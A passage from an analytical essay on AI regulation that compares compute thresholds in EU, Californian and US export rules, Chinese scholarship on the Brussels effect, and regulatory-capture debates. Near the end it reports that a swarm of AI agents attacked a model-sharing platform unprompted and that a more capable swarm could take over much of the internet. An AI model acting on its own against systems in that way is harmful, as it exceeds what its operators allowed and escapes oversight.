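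Yao and colleagues at Fudan University support the complaint about tests, but apply it to both China and the United States. They wrote that each country tries to settle tests, compliance templates and risk categories at home and then promote them abroad to gain a first-mover advantage. They also found that the barrier to entry in AI keeps rising, but blamed the concentration of computing power in a few countries and companies. Exempting a start-up from paperwork does not help if it cannot afford the chips.

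The text of SB 53 also gives the critics some support. California's legislature observed that the major developers had already adopted safety frameworks voluntarily, called this an industry best practice, and made it compulsory. The law also requires large developers to explain how they incorporate "industry-consensus best practices". Companies that already had frameworks had helped form that consensus, and they had less new work to do than a later entrant would.

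Europe has left more room for others to shape the tests. As of October 2026, the Commission had not asked standards bodies to write official standards for general-purpose models, according to European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025). The Commission instead referred developers to a voluntary code of practice.

### Who is above the line

The burden of a 10²⁵ FLOP threshold falls mostly on American companies, which counts against the claim that thresholds protect the leaders. Epoch AI's list of models at or above that level, which runs to about mid-2025, has 33 models, and American companies made 26 of them. Four were Chinese: Doubao-pro from ByteDance, Pangu Ultra from Huawei, and GLM-4 and GLM-4-Plus from Zhipu AI. The French company Mistral made two and Saudi Aramco one. Only Grok-3 and, more speculatively, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 had estimates above 10²⁶ FLOP.

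Followers can stay under the American thresholds even more easily. By the simple formula, none of the five Chinese models in the table above would come near 10²⁶ operations without far more data than Moonshot used for K2. A company that crossed that threshold would have heavier duties only if its revenue also exceeded $500 million. The revenue condition exempts a start-up from those duties but not Alibaba or ByteDance, because California counts the revenue of the whole group.

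Fixed compliance costs also matter less when the threshold is this high. New York's earlier bill covered models whose compute cost more than $100 million. If a developer of such a model spent $2 million on compliance, that would be less than 2 per cent of its computing bill. The same expense could ruin a company that trains small models, but the bill didn't cover such companies.

This counts heavily against the simple version of the Chinese argument, but a fixed threshold protects followers only temporarily. As chips and methods improve, ordinary developers will reach the level that once defined the frontier. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, from the Centre for the Governance of AI, forecast between 103 and 306 models above 10²⁵ FLOP by the end of 2028. Epoch AI projected about 30 notable models above 10²⁶ FLOP by the start of 2027 and more than 200 by the start of 2030. By then, many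 of the companies above the threshold will be followers.

Europe has already had this debate, with France and Germany pushing for a higher threshold to ease the burden on their own companies, according to *EU countries will soon be informed on updating 'systemic' AI model threshold* (Bertuzzi, 2025). Yoshua Bengio and other experts also supported a revision. The two governments thus saw the same problem that Chinese critics see, except that the companies trying to catch up were European.

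The law requires the Commission to change the threshold when necessary to reflect the state of the art. LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026) lists a review among the Commission's priorities for the year. In April, Bertuzzi's *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (2026) reported that the Commission had still not committed to an update, although dozens of models were about to pass the threshold. The July 2026 consolidated text of *Article 51* still sets it at 10²⁵ floating-point operations.

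This delay could disadvantage Chinese developers without anybody intending it. The EU exempts open-source models from some documentation duties, but not if they are classed as posing systemic risk. The difference between 9.7 × 10²⁴ and 10²⁵ FLOP could therefore matter a good deal to Moonshot, which publishes K3's parameters for anyone to download.

California will review its definitions more regularly. From January 2027, its Department of Technology must recommend each year whether to update them so that they continue to cover developers at the frontier. But the legislature can ignore these recommendations, and if it does, the 10²⁶ threshold will increasingly cover developers behind the frontier, as the European one has.

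### Why a freeze or a verification regime would be different

Unlike a freeze on capability, a reporting threshold does not stop anyone from training a larger model. If governments agreed that nobody may build a model more capable than the best one now available, the company that owns that model would keep its customers and its lead in experience, while its rivals could at most match that model. If governments instead capped the compute in a single training run, developers that are behind could still gain by using compute more efficiently, but a country with less advanced models would have to accept the cap before it had caught up. Li's argument is much stronger against a capability freeze than against SB 53.

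It is also hard to verify whether a model crosses a threshold, because outsiders cannot measure compute well. When developers publish too little, Epoch AI estimates compute from a model's benchmark scores. In tests on models with known compute, these estimates were off by a factor of 2.2 on average. Alibaba's Qwen2.5 72B took 7.9 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train, but the method gave 1.5 × 10²⁵, which would have wrongly put it above the EU threshold. Epoch AI also listed 22 models that it believed were below the threshold, though it could not rule out that they were above it.

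A regime that had to be certain whether a model exceeded a compute threshold would need companies' training records, access to their data centres or reports from their cloud providers. For a Chinese developer, such records could show how many restricted chips it has, where it got them and how efficiently it uses them. American officials who set export controls would value that information even if it were collected for another purpose.

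Biden's 2023 order told the Commerce Department to propose a rule requiring American cloud companies to report foreign customers who trained very large models. It used 10²⁶ operations as part of the interim test for which models counted. Washington would have learned about foreign developers' largest training runs on American machines. The department proposed the rule in January 2024 but never finalized it.

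The thresholds now in force require much less. Developers in Europe report their own models to the AI Office, although the office can demand documents and access to a model if it investigates. California relies on what companies publish and report, but its legislature asked the Department of Technology to favour definitions that outsiders can verify. That is sensible for enforcement, but it would also make it easier for competitors to see how much compute a company uses.

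### The same number in export control

In January 2025, shortly before leaving office, the Biden administration issued the AI diffusion rule, which set worldwide limits on exports of advanced chips and, for the first time, of AI models. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* notes that the rule used 10²⁶ FLOP to identify "controlled models". Companies would have needed a licence to send the parameters of such a model to certain countries, and officials would normally have refused one for China. The Trump administration rescinded the rule in May, before companies had to comply with most of it.

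In September 2026, Zhou listed controls on the parameters of advanced closed models as one way the United States tries to turn its technical lead into global hegemony. The diffusion rule fits that description, but Washington had withdrawn it 16 months earlier.

Even so, the best evidence for the Chinese reading is that within 15 months officials used the same number first in a rule about reporting safety tests and then in a rule about which countries could have a model. The number was easy to reuse because in both cases officials wanted a quick way to identify the most powerful models. The 2023 order had also called these models "dual-use", an export-control term for goods with both civilian and military uses. That wording supported Chinese readers who suspected that the order was also about strategic competition.

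The practical effect on China was smaller than the symbolism suggests. The 10²⁶ threshold concerned access to the most powerful closed American models, whose owners guard the parameters closely anyway. It exempted models whose parameters anyone can download, including most of the leading Chinese ones. Only the rule's limits on chips could have slowed Chinese training, and these were based on chip performance, not training compute. Chip controls also began in October 2022, a year before Biden's order, so Washington did not need a safety threshold to restrict China's computing power.

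The two US states that now use the 10²⁶ threshold have no power over export licences. A future administration could copy their definition into a new export control, as the last administration copied the one in the 2023 order, but it could equally choose a different number. A Chinese company would therefore gain little from persuading California to change its law.

### Compute as a proxy for risk

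Western critics attack thresholds on technical grounds that have little to do with China. CERRE's *AI Act and Tech Neutrality* (2025), from a Brussels think tank, argued that FLOP thresholds favour some technical approaches over others and may quickly become a poor proxy for risk. LexisNexis' *EU AI Act systemic-risk designations* (2025) pointed to the difficulties posed by more efficient training, distillation and reinforcement learning. Distillation is especially awkward because a small model can acquire some of a large one's abilities while the compute that produced them is attributed to another company.

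A model's training compute can be a poor guide to its capability. Zhou reports that the testing firm Artificial Analysis ranked Moonshot's Kimi K3 fourth of 189 models, ahead of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8. Yet K3 is not a frontier model under Californian law unless Moonshot trained it on around ten times as much data as K2 or used an enormous amount of compute for reinforcement learning. Inflection-2, an American model from 2023 that few people now remember, used 10²⁵ FLOP, which is the European threshold.

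These definitions are a poor way to burden Chinese competitors, if that was their aim. Their main error, at least in the United States, is to miss capable models trained with little compute, which Chinese companies are unusually good at making. Yao and colleagues cite Stanford's *AI Index Report 2026*, which found that the best American model led the best Chinese one by only 2.7 per cent in March 2026. A threshold based on capability would probably cover more Chinese models than one based on compute.

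A threshold based on test results would give more power to whoever designs the tests, which is what the discourse-power argument warns about. Compute is a crude measure, but 10²⁶ operations is the same amount in Beijing and Sacramento, while what counts as a dangerous score on a biology test depends on the testers' choices. Chinese critics of Western standards therefore have a reason to prefer compute thresholds, though they seldom say so.

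Compute thresholds let developers prepare for their duties in advance, because they have to reserve chips before training. Supporters do not claim that the thresholds measure danger directly. EU law accordingly treats training compute above 10²⁵ floating-point operations as grounds for presuming that a model has high-impact capabilities. Under Article 51 of the AI Act, the Commission can also designate a model below the threshold if its capabilities or impact are equivalent.

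That discretion is arguably a greater risk to a Chinese developer than the threshold itself. Moonshot can calculate how much compute it used to train a model, but it cannot predict whether officials in Brussels will judge the model's impact equivalent. If they designated a Chinese model trained with less than 10²⁵ FLOP but not similar European models, that would support the incumbency argument far better than the threshold does.

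### How China selects models without a compute line

China's main rules for generative AI have no compute threshold. Under measures that took effect in August 2023, a company must undergo a security assessment and file its algorithm with the authorities if it offers the public a service with "public opinion attributes or social mobilisation capacity". The requirement depends on a service's potential influence on people, so it can apply to a chatbot running on a small model. Yao and colleagues describe a wider pattern of regulating by use, with separate rules or guidelines for recommendation algorithms, deepfakes, generative AI, human-like companions and agents.

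Chinese experts do not necessarily reject thresholds. According to Yao and colleagues, many speakers at the 2025 World AI Conference in Shanghai warned that risks could grow sharply once models passed certain capability thresholds, and wanted developers to deal with safety before release. But they meant thresholds for what a model can do, and China's filing rules still do not use a number of that kind.

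The Chinese approach is arguably better at catching harms from models trained with little compute, but by the critics' own standard it is harder on newcomers. A start-up in Hangzhou with one public chatbot needs an assessment before launch, no matter how little compute it used or how little money it makes. California would require nothing of the same company. California is stricter, however, about a very large model that a company uses only internally. The 2023 measures exempt such a model because it does not serve the public, while a large developer in California must still report to the state on the catastrophic risks of using it.

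## The EU AI Act and the Brussels effect in Chinese scholarship

The EU's 10²⁵ threshold is one clause of the AI Act, which also applies to Chinese companies that put AI products on the European market. Chinese legal scholars study the Act closely because several earlier European laws changed how companies and governments behaved outside Europe. Anu Bradford, a law professor at Columbia University, named this the **Brussels effect** in 2012 and expanded it into a book in 2020.

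### Bradford's five conditions

In Bradford's theory, the EU can set rules for much of the world without signing a treaty or threatening anyone, provided that five conditions hold at the same time. Su Kezhen and Shen Wei (2024), of Shanghai Jiao Tong University, used them to judge the AI Act in *欧盟人工智能治理方案会产生“布鲁塞尔效应”吗?* ("Will the EU's AI governance scheme produce a 'Brussels effect'?"):

- **Market size:** Foreign companies would rather meet the rules than lose the market. The EU has about 450 million fairly wealthy consumers.
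- **Regulatory capacity:** Officials have the expertise to write detailed rules and the power to punish companies that break them.
- **Strict standards:** The regulator wants tougher rules than other governments do. A company that meets the toughest rule has usually met the others too.
- **Inelastic targets:** Whatever the rule covers cannot move away. A company can shift its registered office to escape a tax, but it cannot move European shoppers to another country.
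- **Non-divisibility:** Companies find it impossible, or too expensive, to follow the rule in Europe alone.

Non-divisibility can have legal, technical or economic causes. Two companies cannot merge everywhere except Europe, so General Electric had to abandon its purchase of Honeywell in 2001 when the EU blocked the deal, although American regulators had accepted it. Su and Shen's technical example is Google, which had to change its worldwide operations because it could not store data from Europe separately. Apple gave every new iPhone in 2023 the charging port that a coming EU law required because building a separate European model would have cost more.

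Apple's decision illustrates the *de facto* Brussels effect, in which companies apply an EU rule worldwide although no other government asks them to. In the *de jure* effect, other governments adopt similar laws. For example, after the EU restricted hazardous substances in electronics in 2003, China, Japan, South Korea and California adopted similar restrictions. The first effect sometimes leads companies to favor the second, because an exporter that already pays to meet the EU rule gains if its competitors at home have to pay as well.

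A government may copy a European rule because its exporters need it or because it thinks the rule is good, so copying is weaker evidence of European power than it looks.

### What the Act requires, and of whom

The Act sorts AI systems by the harm their use could do to health, safety or fundamental rights.

| Risk tier | Examples | Main duties |
|---|---|---|
| Unacceptable | Social scoring, harmful manipulation | Banned |
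| High | Software that ranks job applicants, marks exams or controls a power grid | Risk management, sound training data, logs, human oversight, an assessment before sale |
| Limited | Chatbots, deepfakes | Telling people that they are dealing with AI |
| Minimal | Spam filters, video games | None |

General-purpose models have a separate set of rules. Fines for banned practices can reach €35 million or 7 per cent of worldwide turnover.

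The EU AI Act applies to companies that sell AI systems in the EU, regardless of their nationality or location, and to foreign companies whose systems produce results for use there. A company in Shenzhen that uses AI to rank job applicants for a factory in Hungary has to comply even if its software never leaves China. *欧盟《人工智能法》合规与风险防控研究报告* (a research report on complying with the Act; East China University of Political Science and Law, 2026) describes the Act's reach as broad extraterritorial effect through market access. The university wrote the report for Chinese companies expanding abroad, which suggests that Shanghai's authorities expect them to comply. However, a Chinese company that follows the Act only for its European customers isn't an example of the Brussels effect.

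The Act's practical meaning depends largely on technical standards. The law requires "appropriate" or "adequate" measures but does not specify how accurate a hiring system must be or how to test it for bias. The Commission therefore asks two private European bodies, CEN and CENELEC, to write harmonised standards. Once the Commission has approved a standard and published a reference to it, officials presume that a company following it complies with the matching part of the law. A company may use another method, but then has to prove that it works.

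Yu Nanping and Shu Zhongsheng (2026) examined this arrangement in *The "Brussels Mirage" under the EU's Digital Sovereignty Strategy*, published in the first issue of Fudan University's *Global AI Innovative Governance*. The joint committee that drafts the standards has more than 300 experts from over 20 countries, but Yu and Shu objected that membership fees keep out many consumer and human rights groups. They also objected that engineers weigh privacy against other interests, which they argued is a job for courts or legislatures. They concluded that the EU has handed part of its rule-setting power to private experts.

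That conclusion is persuasive for the details, which can decide whether a product passes, but it goes too far when applied to the Act as a whole, because no committee can lift a ban or remove hiring software from the high-risk tier.

### How well the conditions fit the Act

The EU's market size gives it influence, at least over companies that earn money there. A developer that gives its model away, as many Chinese companies do, has less European revenue to protect.

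The EU has shown its regulatory capacity in competition law. Su and Shen cited its fines against Google in 2017, 2018 and 2019, which totaled nearly $10 billion. Regulating AI is harder, and Yu and Shu found that national regulators lacked specialists and that several member states were slow to choose the authorities that would enforce the AI Act.

In 2024 the Act easily met the condition of **strict standards**, and Su and Shen called its rules the strictest in the field. The EU has since relaxed the timetable and some of the paperwork requirements.

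The **inelasticity** condition holds for some of the people and companies involved. Job applicants and patients stay in Europe, so companies selling to employers and hospitals there have to follow the Act. But developers and investors can leave, and Su and Shen reported warnings that they would. A company can also withhold a product from the EU, as Meta did in 2024 with its Llama models that could interpret images. Meta complained of unpredictable regulation and released the models elsewhere.

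Su and Shen had the most doubts about **non-divisibility**. Training a model is so expensive that a developer may prefer one compliant version for the whole world. But digital companies can split off their European business, set up separate subsidiaries or write different privacy policies for different countries. Su and Shen thought the Brussels effect might not extend to AI if a developer could cheaply make an "EU special edition" (欧盟特供).

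Some of the Act's duties are probably more likely than others to spread beyond Europe. A developer can easily keep logs or display a chatbot notice for European customers alone, but it cannot easily remove a copyrighted book from a trained model only for Europeans. Once it has tested a model for dangerous abilities, it has the results for every market. The rules on general-purpose models therefore have a better chance of spreading than the rules on high-risk uses, which take up most of the Act.

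### A large market with few large AI companies

In *欧美人工智能治理模式比较及启示* ("A comparison of European and American AI governance models and its lessons"), Yan Shaohua and Yang Zhao (2024) asked why the EU chose law while the United States relied mainly on presidential orders and voluntary commitments. They wrote that in Europe policy comes first and companies adapt to it, while in America the technology comes first and companies help set the government's agenda.

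Yan and Yang gave three reasons. The EU has a long tradition of regulating digital technology, and its own AI companies were too small to lobby as effectively as the large American ones. It also needed common rules to create a single market, because 27 different national laws would have made it hard for a Spanish start-up to sell in Poland. The United States already had a national market, so its companies expected a federal law to cost them more than they would gain from it.

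The third reason matters for the discourse-power argument because it gives the EU a purely internal motive. Yan and Yang thought the EU also had an external aim. They described the EU as a "normative power", which gains influence by setting standards for others, and expected it to use its market to get ahead of other regulators.

Several other Chinese authors agree that the EU uses its market to make up for what its companies lack. He Jingjing (2024), of the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences, argued in *欧盟《人工智能法》的域外适用与中国方案建构* ("Extraterritorial effect of the EU AI Act and China's response strategy") that the EU wanted to spread its view of digital human rights, protect its position in the AI market and seize rule-making power early. *欧盟人工智能监管体制研究报告*, a report on the EU's system of AI regulation from Shanghai International Studies University (2026), added that the EU uses privacy and competition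 law to limit the AI giants' expansion.

These authors are right that the EU has far more influence over AI rules than over AI development. According to Stanford University figures cited by Yu and Shu, American companies developed about 73 per cent of leading large models in 2025 and Chinese companies 15 per cent. The EU receives only 6 per cent of the world's funding for AI start-ups.

It is less certain whether such influence can last without strong companies. In an October 2025 article for *Global Times*, Xiao Qian expected the EU's discourse power in standards bodies to grow, but thought its technology was too weak and too dependent on foreign suppliers to make it a "third pole" beside China and the United States. He Jingjing had warned in 2024 that the complexity of AI, differences between national rules and a shortage of regulatory capacity might limit the Act's reach abroad.

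### The "Brussels Mirage"

Yu and Shu went further, arguing that the Brussels effect had largely not occurred. They borrowed the phrase "Brussels Mirage" from the legal scholar Anna-Julia Saiger, who used it in 2025 to describe how little the Act had spread. In their view, European leaders and academics had celebrated the EU as a global standard-setter before most of the Act applied, and this reputation hid the lack of evidence. Their argument reverses the idea of discourse power, since they claim the EU persuaded people to talk about its influence without gaining much of it.

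Their evidence covers both kinds of Brussels effect, on companies and on governments. In July 2025, Meta refused to sign the Commission's voluntary code of practice for general-purpose models, and Elon Musk's xAI signed only the safety and security chapter. Japan passed a law that mainly promotes AI, while Singapore and India issued mostly non-binding guidance.

The evidence about companies is selective. Most of the leading American developers (OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and Amazon) signed the full code. But their signatures don't prove a Brussels effect unless the companies also follow the code for models or services they don't sell in Europe.

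Western scholars had reached similar conclusions about governments. Almada (2025), in *Will the EU AI Act Shape Global Regulation?*, saw good reasons to doubt that the Act would become a global standard. Crum (2025), in *Brussels effect or experimentalism?*, found that the Act's influence abroad looked more like "experimentalist governance", in which governments try different rules and learn from one another's results.

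*The Brussels Side-Effect* (Almada and Radu, 2024) argues, in Yu and Shu's summary, that countries that copy the Act will also copy its defects and may weaken the European values it was meant to promote.

### Delay and American pressure

The EU began to revise the Act before most of it applied. The standards bodies CEN and CENELEC had until April 2025 to finish the standards for high-risk systems, but the chair of one of their working groups confirmed in August 2024 that the standards would be eight months late. In November 2025 the Commission proposed postponing the high-risk rules as part of its Digital Omnibus package. Parliament adopted its negotiating position on 26 March 2026 by 569 votes to 45, with 23 abstentions, according to *The EU AI Act's First Revision* (2026), a commentary from the Fudan centre. The Council, which represents the member states, gave final approval on 29 June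 (EUbusiness, *Final green light for simpler, streamlined EU rules on artificial intelligence*, 2026).

The rules for stand-alone high-risk systems, such as hiring software, will apply from 2 December 2027, 16 months later than planned. The rules for AI inside products such as medical devices and lifts will follow on 2 August 2028. The rest of the Act changed much less. The bans and the duties for general-purpose models already applied, and the duty to tell people when they are dealing with AI took effect on schedule in August 2026, as Mills (2026) noted in *EU AI Act Deadlines Extended to December 2027*. Parliament also added a ban on "nudifier" apps, which make sexual images of real people without their consent.

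Yu and Shu treated the postponement as proof that the EU was losing its power to regulate. Because the Commission had wanted to link the main duties to the standards, they warned that the duties would remain suspended until the standards were ready. But Parliament insisted on fixed dates, according to the Future of Life Institute's *The EU AI Act Newsletter #99*, and the final law includes them, so companies will have to comply on those dates even if the standards are late again.

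Raposo (2026), who considers the Act too demanding, criticised the revision from the opposite side in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, calling the changes "more cosmetic than real" because they mainly gave Brussels more time. If that is right, the EU has not given up strict rules, and Yu and Shu overstated its retreat.

The delay may have done more damage abroad. *EU Dependence on U.S. Technology* (2026), from the Spanish research foundation Funcas, warned that announcing strict rules and then postponing them would make the EU less credible as a global rule-setter without making its companies more competitive. In 2026, a government considering copying the high-risk rules could not see how they worked in Europe, because nobody there had to follow them yet.

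American pressure was one of several causes. At the Paris summit in February 2025, Vice-President JD Vance warned that too much regulation could kill AI. That July, the Trump administration announced that it would promote exports of a complete American AI package, from chips and models to standards. Yu and Shu argued that American companies, backed by their government, no longer treated European rules as the default. But European companies also wanted relief, and that month Airbus, the chip-equipment maker ASML, Mistral, Siemens Energy and others signed an open letter asking for a two-year pause. Because of this lobbying and the late standards, it is hard to say how much American pressure achieved.

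### South Korea as a test case

South Korea is a good test of the *de jure* effect because it trades heavily with Europe, has strong AI companies and followed the EU's hazardous-substances rules. Its AI Basic Act took effect in January 2026, before the EU's high-risk rules. The Act places extra duties on "high-impact" AI in areas such as health care, hiring and lending, and requires large foreign providers to appoint a local representative. Both requirements resemble those in the EU law.

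The Korean law's differences from the EU Act are just as important. It has no list of banned uses, and much of it deals with promoting the industry. Its highest administrative fine is 30 million won, about $20,000, and the government promised companies at least a year without fines. The government's 2025 draft decree set the threshold for the most powerful models at 10²⁶ operations, the American figure, rather than the EU's 10²⁵.

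South Korea thus borrowed Europe's way of sorting risks but rejected its penalties. This fits both what Yu and Shu call "selective adoption" and Crum's account of governments learning from one another. South Korea borrowed too much for the Brussels effect to be a mirage, but a company that has met the Korean rules would still have a lot of work to do before it could sell high-risk software in Europe.

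### Whether the Act helps to contain China

A few Chinese authors connect the Act, or the EU's wider conduct, to efforts to hold China back. Jia Ruizhe and Li Yang (2025), in *欧盟《人工智能法案》对北京市科技产业的影响及应对* ("The EU AI Act's effect on Beijing's technology industry, and how to respond"), advised the city to watch for possible "new small yards" and "new high walls" in frontier technology. The terms adapt "small yard, high fence", the Biden administration's phrase for strict controls on a few key technologies. Their practical advice to the city included adjusting cross-border business and paying more attention to data security.

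Han Yonghui and colleagues (2025), in *人工智能全球治理的现状、困境和中国路径* ("Global AI governance: present state, difficulties and China's path"), made the broader accusation that the United States and the EU restrict exports of AI technology, obstruct cooperation and use rules as weapons to dominate rule-making. These complaints are mostly about trade restrictions. They described the AI Act's risk tiers neutrally, as part of a worldwide turn towards regulation.

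Song Lilei and Chen Yue (2024), in *“去风险”视域下欧盟人工智能战略的推进及影响* ("The EU's AI strategy from the perspective of 'de-risking'"), saw the Act as a sign of the EU's determination to pursue de-risking. This is the EU's policy of reducing dependence on foreign suppliers, especially Chinese ones, without cutting trade altogether. Their view lends further support to the containment reading, but the dates make de-risking doubtful as an explanation of why the EU wrote the law. The Commission proposed the Act in April 2021, and its president, Ursula von der Leyen, made de-risking the centre of her China policy only in March 2023. De-risking could still influence how officials enforce the Act.

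The Act's burden also suggests that its aim is not to contain China. Most of the models above its 10²⁵ threshold are American, as are most of the giants that Shanghai International Studies University believes Brussels wants to restrain. Su and Shen also observed that EU regulators often act against leading American companies. Washington has fought the Act, which it would have little reason to do if the Act were part of a common Western plan against China.

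Yan and Yang described another transatlantic quarrel of this kind. ETSI, a European telecommunications standards body, has more than 900 member organisations from over 60 countries, including American companies such as Apple and Cisco. American officials complained that Europe had begun to shut foreign companies' experts out of its standards work. Chinese authors make the same complaint about the West as a whole.

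The Act could still hurt Chinese companies unintentionally. Su and Shen noted that in the six months after the EU's data protection law, the GDPR, took effect in 2018, smaller European technology companies struggled to raise money, while large ones gained an advantage because they were able to comply. If the AI Act works the same way, it will give large companies such as Google and Alibaba an unfair advantage over start-ups in both Europe and China.

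The European case therefore supports the claim that governments compete to write rules more than it supports the containment reading. The Commission writes on its page about the Act that the law "positions Europe to play a leading role globally". This ambition puts the EU in competition with Washington as much as with Beijing.

### Lessons for China's own law

Chinese authors who distrust the EU's motives often recommend that China use its methods. Su and Shen wanted China to achieve a "Chinese version of the Brussels effect". They proposed a basic AI law with general principles, light limits on research, and tools such as regulatory sandboxes, in which companies test new products under official supervision. Stricter special laws would cover widely used applications. They advised legislators to choose inelastic targets and non-divisible standards for these special laws so that the rules would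 spread abroad.

This plan has a weakness under Bradford's conditions. China's market is huge, but OpenAI and Anthropic don't offer their chatbots in mainland China, so they have no sales there to lose by ignoring its rules. Carmakers and phone companies that sell there have much more reason to adapt. Chinese rules for general-purpose AI are more likely to spread through Chinese companies' exports.

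Xu Wei and Zhang Limei (2024), in *人工智能立法：欧盟经验与中国路径* ("AI legislation: the EU's experience and China's path"), also supported a general law with more specific rules beneath it, and hoped that fair rules with a global outlook would increase China's discourse power. They wanted clear safety limits to prevent *fan anquanhua*, the overstretching of security, from harming innovation. Chinese officials normally accuse Washington of this overstretching, but Xu and Zhang warned China's own legislators against it.

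In *欧盟人工智能监管沙盒制度的功能、局限及其启示* ("The functions, limits and lessons of the EU's AI regulatory sandboxes"), Zhang Guangwei (2024) wrote that sandboxes could help small companies enter the market, but criticised the EU for not reducing participants' liability if a test injures someone. Zhang thought China should borrow the idea, with separate goals for each industry and clear rules on liability and on leaving the sandbox. Yu and Shu were less impressed, writing that European sandboxes give companies free legal advice but no real exemptions, so small companies have little reason to join.

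Yan and Yang concluded that China has to compete with the United States over technology and with the EU over rules. They thought China could combine the two models, because it has a strong AI industry and the unified market that Europe is still building. They put innovation first and warned against regulation so comprehensive that it would hold the industry back.

By 2026 Yu and Shu were advising China not to hurry into a comprehensive AI law. They preferred to keep its data and cybersecurity laws and its separate rules for each use of AI, and to add to them as problems appear. They summed this up as improving governance through development instead of setting it in advance. They also told China to reject "technological hegemony", although the same article lists "future global technological dominance" among the core issues in AI.

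Europe's delays support only part of this advice. The high-risk rules fell behind schedule largely because the technical standards and national authorities were not ready, and a narrow law on hiring software would have needed both too. Yu and Shu also recommend developing standards and legislation together. That deals with the problem more directly, and China could do it with or without a comprehensive law.

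## Regulatory capture: a Western criticism taken up in China

Companies often help write the rules and standards they will have to follow, because they know the technology best. Economists have studied since the 1970s how this can go wrong, and American critics of AI safety rules have borrowed the economists' vocabulary. Chinese writers then borrowed it from the Americans, often turning a complaint about large companies into one about the United States.

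### Capture, rivals' costs and bootleggers

**Regulatory capture** occurs when regulation is bent to serve the firms it should control. George Stigler, an economist at the University of Chicago, gave the classic account in *The Theory of Economic Regulation* (1971). He treated regulation as something an industry can obtain from politicians in return for votes and money. A rule that keeps out new competitors may bring a few companies millions of dollars each while costing every customer a few dollars a year, so the companies hire lobbyists and most customers never hear of the rule. One of Stigler's examples was the US Civil Aeronautics Board, which had not let any new major airline start since its creation in 1938.

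Steven Salop and David Scheffman described a related strategy in *Raising Rivals' Costs* (1983). A company can gain from an expense it has to pay itself if the expense hurts its competitors more. If a safety rule costs every AI developer $100 million a year, a company with 100 million customers pays $1 per customer, and one with a million customers pays $100. If the smaller company leaves the market and the larger one can then charge $5 more a year, the larger one gains $4 per customer.

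A company can do this without influencing a regulator, for instance by buying up scarce chips. The theory also means that a company's willingness to follow its own proposed rule doesn't prove that the proposal is disinterested.

The American economist Bruce Yandle proposed the **bootleggers and Baptists** theory in 1983. It is named after two groups that supported laws against Sunday alcohol sales in parts of the American South. Baptists supported the laws because they thought drinking was wrong. Bootleggers, who sold alcohol illegally, liked them because shops could not compete with them that day. The two groups did not have to meet or lie, and such laws may still reduce drinking.

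The investor Marc Andreessen, whose firm backs AI start-ups, applied Yandle's theory to AI in June 2023. He described people who sincerely feared AI as the Baptists, and executives who wanted the government to protect them from competition as the bootleggers. But an AI executive can be both, so motives are harder to separate than in Yandle's example.

### Ng, LeCun and Sacks

In October 2023, shortly before the Bletchley summit, Andrew Ng told the *Australian Financial Review* that some large technology companies were stoking fear of human extinction because they would rather not compete with open-source models. Ng had co-founded Google's deep-learning team and later worked as chief scientist at the Chinese company Baidu. By 2023 he ran a fund that builds AI start-ups, which save a lot of money when they can use free models.

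That same month, Yann LeCun, then chief AI scientist at Meta, accused Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic of attempting regulatory capture, and warned that a few companies would end up controlling AI. Meta was giving away its Llama models at the time, so rules against open models would have hurt it more than the companies he accused. LeCun repeated the charge in November 2025, after Anthropic reported that Chinese state-backed hackers had used its Claude model. He said people were using dubious studies to regulate open models out of existence.

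In October 2025, David Sacks, then Donald Trump's adviser on AI and cryptocurrency, accused Anthropic of a regulatory-capture strategy based on "fear-mongering". He blamed the company for state laws that he said were damaging start-ups. Sacks is also a venture capitalist, and venture capitalists make money when new companies can challenge old ones. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, answered that the company had backed the exemption in California's SB 53 for companies with revenue below $500 million.

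The critics' interests don't prove them wrong, just as Anthropic's don't prove its warnings false. But the simple version of their theory fits poorly with what happened in 2024, when California's legislature passed an earlier bill, SB 1047. It would have required developers of the most expensive models to adopt safety plans and made them liable for catastrophic harm. OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed it. Anthropic gave it cautious support after the legislature had weakened it, and the governor vetoed it. This opposition suggests that most of the large laboratories didn't expect the bill to benefit them. Geoffrey Hinton's case also fits the theory poorly, since he left Google in 2023 to speak freely about AI's dangers.

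### Amodei's September proposals

By the summer of 2026, Moonshot AI's release of Kimi K3 had turned the American quarrel over open models into a quarrel about China. According to *Dario Amodei Says He's Not Against Open Models* (2026), supporters of open models blamed Anthropic for pushing the Trump administration towards closed ones. Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, said that they had misunderstood him and that he opposed selling chips to China. That week, *Closed-model protection call due to anxiety of competition* (2026), a column in the state-owned China Daily, attributed the call to protect closed models to anxiety about competition.

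On 12 September Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, called on the industry to slow down. He gave two reasons. AI had begun to speed up the development of the next generation of AI, and that summer a swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked the model-sharing platform Hugging Face without anyone telling them to. Amodei feared that within 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm could take over much of the internet. He thought that an extra year or two for safety research could greatly reduce the danger, and proposed three steps:

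1. **Embedded evaluators:** Every frontier company gives outside evaluators, such as METR, lasting access like that of its own employees. Anthropic committed itself to this immediately.
2. **Democratic coordination:** Companies in democracies agree on common safety standards and on limits to the pace of AI progress. They would need government help, because some forms of coordination raise legal problems.
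3. **Global coordination:** The United States and other democracies try to reach agreements with authoritarian governments, with ways to verify that everyone complies.

The proposals on China followed from Amodei's view, as summarised in *The Race to What?* (Bauschard, 2026), that the democracies could slow down only by as much as their lead over Chinese projects. If American companies are eight months ahead, they can spend up to eight months on extra safety work before a Chinese company overtakes them. Anything that slows China adds to that time.

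Amodei therefore asked Washington to "not sell powerful AI chips or semiconductor manufacturing equipment to China" (Stan, 2026, *Beijing calls Amodei’s AI slowdown plan a Cold War script*). He also wanted action against chip smuggling, Chinese companies' remote use of foreign data centres, and distillation. According to Global Times' *Anthropic CEO's China-targeted AI curbs driven by commercial interests* (2026), he openly intended these measures to hold China back and expected them, if carried out well, to "widen America's lead significantly" over the following three to five years.

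His company, Anthropic, had already taken this position in May, when it called for tighter controls on computing power so that democracies could secure "a commanding lead by 2028". Amodei also told CBS that he had "a hawkish position on China", which Shultz (2026) noted with some alarm in *Dario Amodei Anoints Himself U.S. Secretary of State and Ambassador to China*.

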